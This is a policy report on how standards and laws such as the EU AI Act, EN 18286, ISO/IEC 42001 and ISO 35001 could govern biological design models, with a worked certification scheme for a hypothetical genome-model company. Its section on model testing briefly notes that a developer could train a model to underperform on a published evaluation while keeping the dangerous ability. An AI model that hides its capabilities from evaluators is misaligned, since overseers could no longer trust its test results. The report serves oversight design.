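Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to run a quality management system. Providers can show that they meet such a duty by following a *harmonised standard*, a European standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. This gives them a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that an authority that doubts a provider's compliance then has to disprove it.

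ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate for supporting the EU's AI Act. In 2023, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service, found in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al.) that the international standards then under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements. A year later, the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was not aligned with the Act in its objectives or approach.

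The main problem was that international AI standards, according to the JRC, tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the EU AI Act protects individuals. Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness when applied to the developer of a genome model.

The JRC also wanted standards to cover the AI product throughout its life, as well as the organisation behind it. It wanted requirements clear enough for an assessor to verify, and pointed out that a document containing only guidance can't give a presumption of conformity, which would rule out ISO/IEC 23894.

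The JRC expected providers to show that their safeguards work by testing them with suitable metrics and thresholds, and did not want a standard to prescribe safeguards for every AI system. If the 40-person company claimed that removing human viruses from its training data had made its model safe, it would need a test result to support the claim and a reason for treating that result as good enough.

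The brief gives its authors' views, which may differ from official policy. But the European Commission also says it requested a new standard because the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system that the Act requires.

### EN 18286 and the genome company

The new standard is EN 18286, called prEN 18286 in draft. CEN wrote it with CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the two bodies' joint AI committee had adopted the proposal for this standard. It also reported that the committee had declined to develop two other standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO/IEC because of Europe's particular circumstances.

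CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286 in July 2026. The Commission then listed the standard in the Official Journal, and it became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers who follow it are now presumed to meet Article 17 of the EU AI Act, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The presumption doesn't extend to the Act's other requirements. Politis' *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*, a Cypriot news report on a European Parliament briefing, says the remaining harmonised standards were still in development.

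A developer that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 system could reuse part of it. The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* describes an annex that matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

The 40-person company would gain no legal benefit from EN 18286, because its model is probably not high-risk under the Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Designing DNA for research is in neither group, and the Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. If another company built a diagnostic device on the genome model, that company would normally have to meet the high-risk duties.

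The company could still follow EN 18286 voluntarily. The standard's focus on health and safety should make it harder for the company to leave an epidemic off its list of risks. However, CEN-CENELEC says the standard is not specific to any sector, and gives critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. A standard this broad is unlikely to specify which viral capabilities a developer must test.

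### The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001

CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 without modification on 13 March 2026 as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. According to the European edition's foreword, national standards bodies had until September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

That obligation applies to standards bodies, not to companies, so CEN's adoption of the standard does not require any developer to use it. Certification to it also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission says that each harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal will have an annex matching its clauses to the Act's requirements. The contents list of EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 shows no such annex.

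Adoption may still have commercial effects, since a public buyer in Europe might prefer to cite a European standard in a contract. But a funder shouldn't take "EN" on a certificate to mean the EU has approved how the developer manages risk.

### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives international standards a smaller role. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice. A developer could cite ISO/IEC 42001 there, but the law doesn't require a certificate or treat one as proof of compliance.

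The law's thresholds would exclude almost every developer of a biological design model. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the duty to publish a framework applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By the estimate given earlier, Evo 2 used about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the first threshold is roughly 45 times that. The law also covers only models that are general in their output and adaptable to many tasks, which a genome model probably isn't.

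Illinois legislators have sought to require outside audits of large AI developers. An audit would give the public more than a developer's own account of its framework, but audits with similar thresholds would miss the same companies.

Computing power is a poor guide to biological danger. A small model trained on the right viruses may be more useful for altering a pathogen than a much larger one trained on plants. A law meant for biological models would need a different trigger, such as what the model can do or which organisms are in its training data.

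### Four possible routes

A certificate could cover biological models in at least four ways. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply a biorisk management standard to AI developers, so three of these are hypothetical schemes based on the existing standards, as the table shows. The fourth, testing each model, has advocates, but they mostly recommend it as good practice and not as certification.

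| Route | How it would work | Advocates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider scope for ISO 35001 | The current revision adds developers of certain models to the organisations covered | None found; hypothetical | Most of the standard concerns physical materials |
| Biological supplement to ISO/IEC 42001 | A new document adds controls that a developer can't exclude | None found for biology; hypothetical | It could require tests but not set a pass mark |
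| One system audited to both standards | A developer with a laboratory joins its two management systems | None found for model developers; hypothetical | It can't include a purely computational developer |
| Assessment of each model | Outside evaluators test the model's capabilities and safeguards before release | Biosecurity researchers and, for some general-purpose models, the EU code | The tests may be wrong |

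### Widening ISO 35001

ISO 35001 has the better method for finding hazards, because it starts from what could cause harm. The group revising it expects to publish by November 2028 and could extend the scope to organisations that develop models able to design or alter hazardous biological agents. It would also have to change the definition of biorisk, which currently requires the source of harm to be biological material, and limit most of clause 8 to organisations that hold such material.

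The new scope would be hard to word. If it covered any organisation that works with dangerous sequences, it would include every university that keeps a database of viral genomes, but if it covered only models *intended* for work on pathogens, a general genome model could fall outside it. A better criterion might be whether a model can generate sequences for viruses that infect people or animals, or predict the effects of mutations in those viruses. The developer would then have to do some testing to find out whether the standard applied.

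ISO has already dealt with digital sequences in ISO 20688-2 (2024), its standard on making synthetic genes. The standard includes biosecurity screening, in which a supplier checks an ordered sequence before making it. The supplier can still refuse to produce the physical DNA, whereas a model developer has no similar chance to intervene after publishing the weights.

The committee revising the standard is another obstacle. ISO assigned the revision to technical committee 212, which deals with medical laboratories. Its experts know a lot about biosafety cabinets and pathogen storage, but probably less about training data and model weights. They might also reasonably object that a long argument about AI would delay changes that laboratories need. Anyone who wants the wider scope would need to approach their national standards body soon, since these bodies comment and vote on ISO's drafts.

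### Adding compulsory controls to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 already applies to the 40-person company, but the company can leave out almost any control if it justifies doing so. A supplement for biological design models could make a short list of controls mandatory. The 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 27701 is a precedent from information security. It added privacy requirements to ISO/IEC 27001, and auditors could assess an organisation against both standards together.

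A biological supplement might require the developer to:

- include the model and its release in the certified scope
- assess a fixed set of hazards, including changes to host range, immune evasion, transmission and evasion of DNA suppliers' screening
- test the final version of the model, both as trained and after further training for harmful purposes
- involve a virologist who did not build the model
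- give a named person outside the training team authority to stop a release
- keep a record of every copy of the weights until publication.

These controls would solve several problems with the thin risk register. The auditor wouldn't need to argue that pathogen design is foreseeable, because it would already be on the compulsory list. The JRC supports the general approach, though it doesn't mention biology. It expects requirements for all sectors, with additions for particular sectors or types of system where necessary.

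A supplement still couldn't set a limit on acceptable danger, because the drafting rules for ISO management-system standards forbid test methods and performance levels. The supplement could require a test for human viruses, but it couldn't specify the test or the result that should stop a release. A separate technical standard or a law would have to specify those.

A biological supplement would also take time to write. CEN and CENELEC needed about two years to turn the proposal for EN 18286 into a published standard, with a law and the Commission's request behind them. According to Politis, the wider set of standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The supplement would have much less political support, and many of the people qualified to write it would work for the developers it covered.

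### Auditing one system to both standards

A developer with its own laboratory could combine ISO 35001 and ISO/IEC 42001 in one management system and seek a certificate to each, without waiting for a new standard.

Combining the two management systems would be most useful if the laboratory's findings affected decisions about the model. Suppose the company opens a small laboratory and builds a bacteriophage that its model designed, and the phage infects a much wider range of bacteria than the model predicted. Under ISO 35001, the laboratory would investigate the unexpected result as an incident. In a combined system, the incident report could also trigger a new risk assessment of the model under clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 42001. If the systems were separate, the report might stay in the laboratory's files while the AI team prepared the model for release.

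Combining the two standards can't fill the gaps they share. For example, neither limits what the model may do or requires the developer to test designs that only outside users would request. Two certificates would look more reassuring than one, even though neither auditor had to examine those designs.

A company with no biological materials can't properly take this route at all.

### Testing each model

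The remaining route would be to inspect the model itself, much like the fire extinguisher described at the beginning. An independent evaluator would measure what the model can do, try to defeat its safeguards and compare the results with limits set beforehand. The assessment would apply only to the version tested, regardless of any certificate the developer held.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends this kind of testing before release, and the EU code of practice usually requires outside evaluators for the general-purpose models it covers. Suitable general rules also exist in ISO/IEC 17065, for bodies that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17025, for testing laboratories. However, certification bodies lack an agreed biological test with an agreed limit.

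The assessment should identify the exact file that the evaluator tested. One way is to record its *hash*, a short code computed from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. A user could compute the hash of a downloaded model and compare it with the one in the report. If the company had submitted version 7 for testing but published version 9, the hashes wouldn't match.

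Even a fairly good test would pass some dangerous models. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and that a test detects 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the 190 harmless ones. It would pass 173 models, 2 of which are dangerous.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless models | 19 | 171 | 190 |
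| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

A model has a 1 in 20 chance of being dangerous before the test and a 2 in 173 chance, or about 1 in 87, after passing it. That is a large improvement, but two dangerous models still have a certificate. Most of the flagged models are harmless, and their developers would have good reason to complain.

A test's real error rates would be hard to measure, since researchers can't safely build dangerous viruses to check its results. A developer could also train its model to do badly on a published test without removing the underlying ability. Evaluators might keep part of the test secret to guard against this and to avoid giving malicious users a list of useful designs, but outsiders would then find it harder to judge the test.

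A pass also shows only how the model performed on the day of the test, before newer AI tools became available. The evaluator could retest a hosted model and suspend approval if it failed. If the weights had been published, a later failure would mainly serve as a warning.

### The most complete scheme for one company

A biological supplement and model testing would work best together. Testing can show that a model writes a dangerous sequence, but it can't easily show which data the company trained it on or whether anyone hid an earlier bad result. A management-system auditor can check those records but can't tell from them what the model can do. The scheme would also need an outside panel to set the limit, because the supplement and the testing would both leave that decision to the company.

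Suppose the funder of the 40-person company makes its grant conditional on all three. ISO 35001 would still not apply because the company has no laboratory, but the supplement would borrow the standard's method of starting with hazards. The work would divide as follows.

| What the company documents | Who checks it | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| A scope that includes the genome model and its release | The management-system auditor | The company, within the supplement's rules |
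| A list of biological hazards | The auditor, with a virologist as technical expert | The company can add hazards but not remove compulsory ones |
| Training data and the viruses it left out | The auditor, using a sample of records | The company |
| Test results for the exact file it plans to publish | The independent evaluator | The evaluator, on which tests to run |
| The limit on what a published model may do | The outside panel | The panel, before testing starts |
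| The risk that remains after safeguards | The panel, using the evaluator's report | The panel, for any release of the weights |

The process would begin in January, when the panel sets a limit. The panel might decide that the company can't publish the weights if experts working for two weeks can get the model to write a plausible genome for a virus that infects humans. The company would then train the model, test it, correct what it could, and send the finished file to the evaluator in April.

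The funder should choose and pay the evaluator, because the experiment in Gujarat suggests that auditors chosen and paid by the companies they check may be too lenient. The funder should also make sure that the evaluator's team includes virologists. The JRC expects European standards for AI assessments to set criteria for assessors' competence, and a biological scheme would need its own criteria.

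Suppose the evaluator reports in May that the original model stayed within the limit, but that after a day of further training it wrote a plausible human virus. The panel refuses to let the company publish the weights. The company can retrain the model and submit a new file, or ask for permission to host the model for vetted researchers, but it will miss its June deadline with either option.

The panel, rather than the company, would decide whether the residual risk is acceptable for a public release, and could stop the release if it isn't. The company would still decide how to build the model, which safeguards to try and whether to release anything at all. It could appeal if it thought the evaluator had made a mistake, though a different evaluator should hear the appeal.

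A panel of virologists might block a useful model because they would take the blame for misuse but get no credit for a vaccine. Publishing the panel's reasons, without the dangerous details, would help outsiders notice if the panel had become too cautious or too lenient. The panel should also include people who understand the benefits of the research, and perhaps someone who can speak for the public.

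### The cost for small and academic developers

The scheme would be expensive for a small group because much of the cost doesn't depend on the group's size. If the management system took half of one person's time, it would use 1.25% of staff time in a company of 40, but over 8% in a university group of six. The small group would also have trouble finding an internal auditor who hadn't worked on the model.

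Testing costs would rise with the number of versions. Suppose an assessment costs €30,000, an invented figure. A university group that published three versions during a project with a €300,000 grant would spend 30% of the grant on testing. For a company with a budget of €6 million, the same three tests would take 1.5% of the budget. The university group might release fewer improvements, combine them into one large update, or publish the model without certification.

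European lawmakers have dealt with a similar problem mainly by simplifying documentation for small and medium-sized companies in the 2026 amendments to the AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The draft of EN 18286 lets providers take their size into account, but CEN-CENELEC still expects the rigour and protection that the law requires.

That is a sensible principle for biological models too. A group of six people could keep its risk criteria, hazard list and approvals in one short document. But it shouldn't get an easier capability test, because a dangerous model can cause as much harm when a small group publishes it as when a large one does.

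Most groups might not need the full assessment. A short screening could first check what the model was trained on and whether it generates sequences, and could exempt, for example, a model that only classifies plant genes. About half of the advanced tools in RAND's index needed no immediate action, and the share of all biological tools that could skip the full assessment would probably be higher.

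A university could also use one management system for all its groups that train biological models, with a single biosecurity adviser and common procedures. The university should not supply the whole release panel, though, since it benefits from its researchers' publications. Funders could pay directly for a shared evaluator, which would keep testing costs out of individual grants and mean that groups don't choose their own evaluators.

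The largest lasting cost may be hosting the model after the assessment. Publishing weights is nearly free, while hosting a model for approved users requires servers, staff and identity checks for as long as people want to use it. A university group that can't afford this might have to abandon a model that is too dangerous to publish, even if supervised access would be safe and useful. A shared hosting service, funded by governments or research charities, would give such groups an alternative to publishing the weights.
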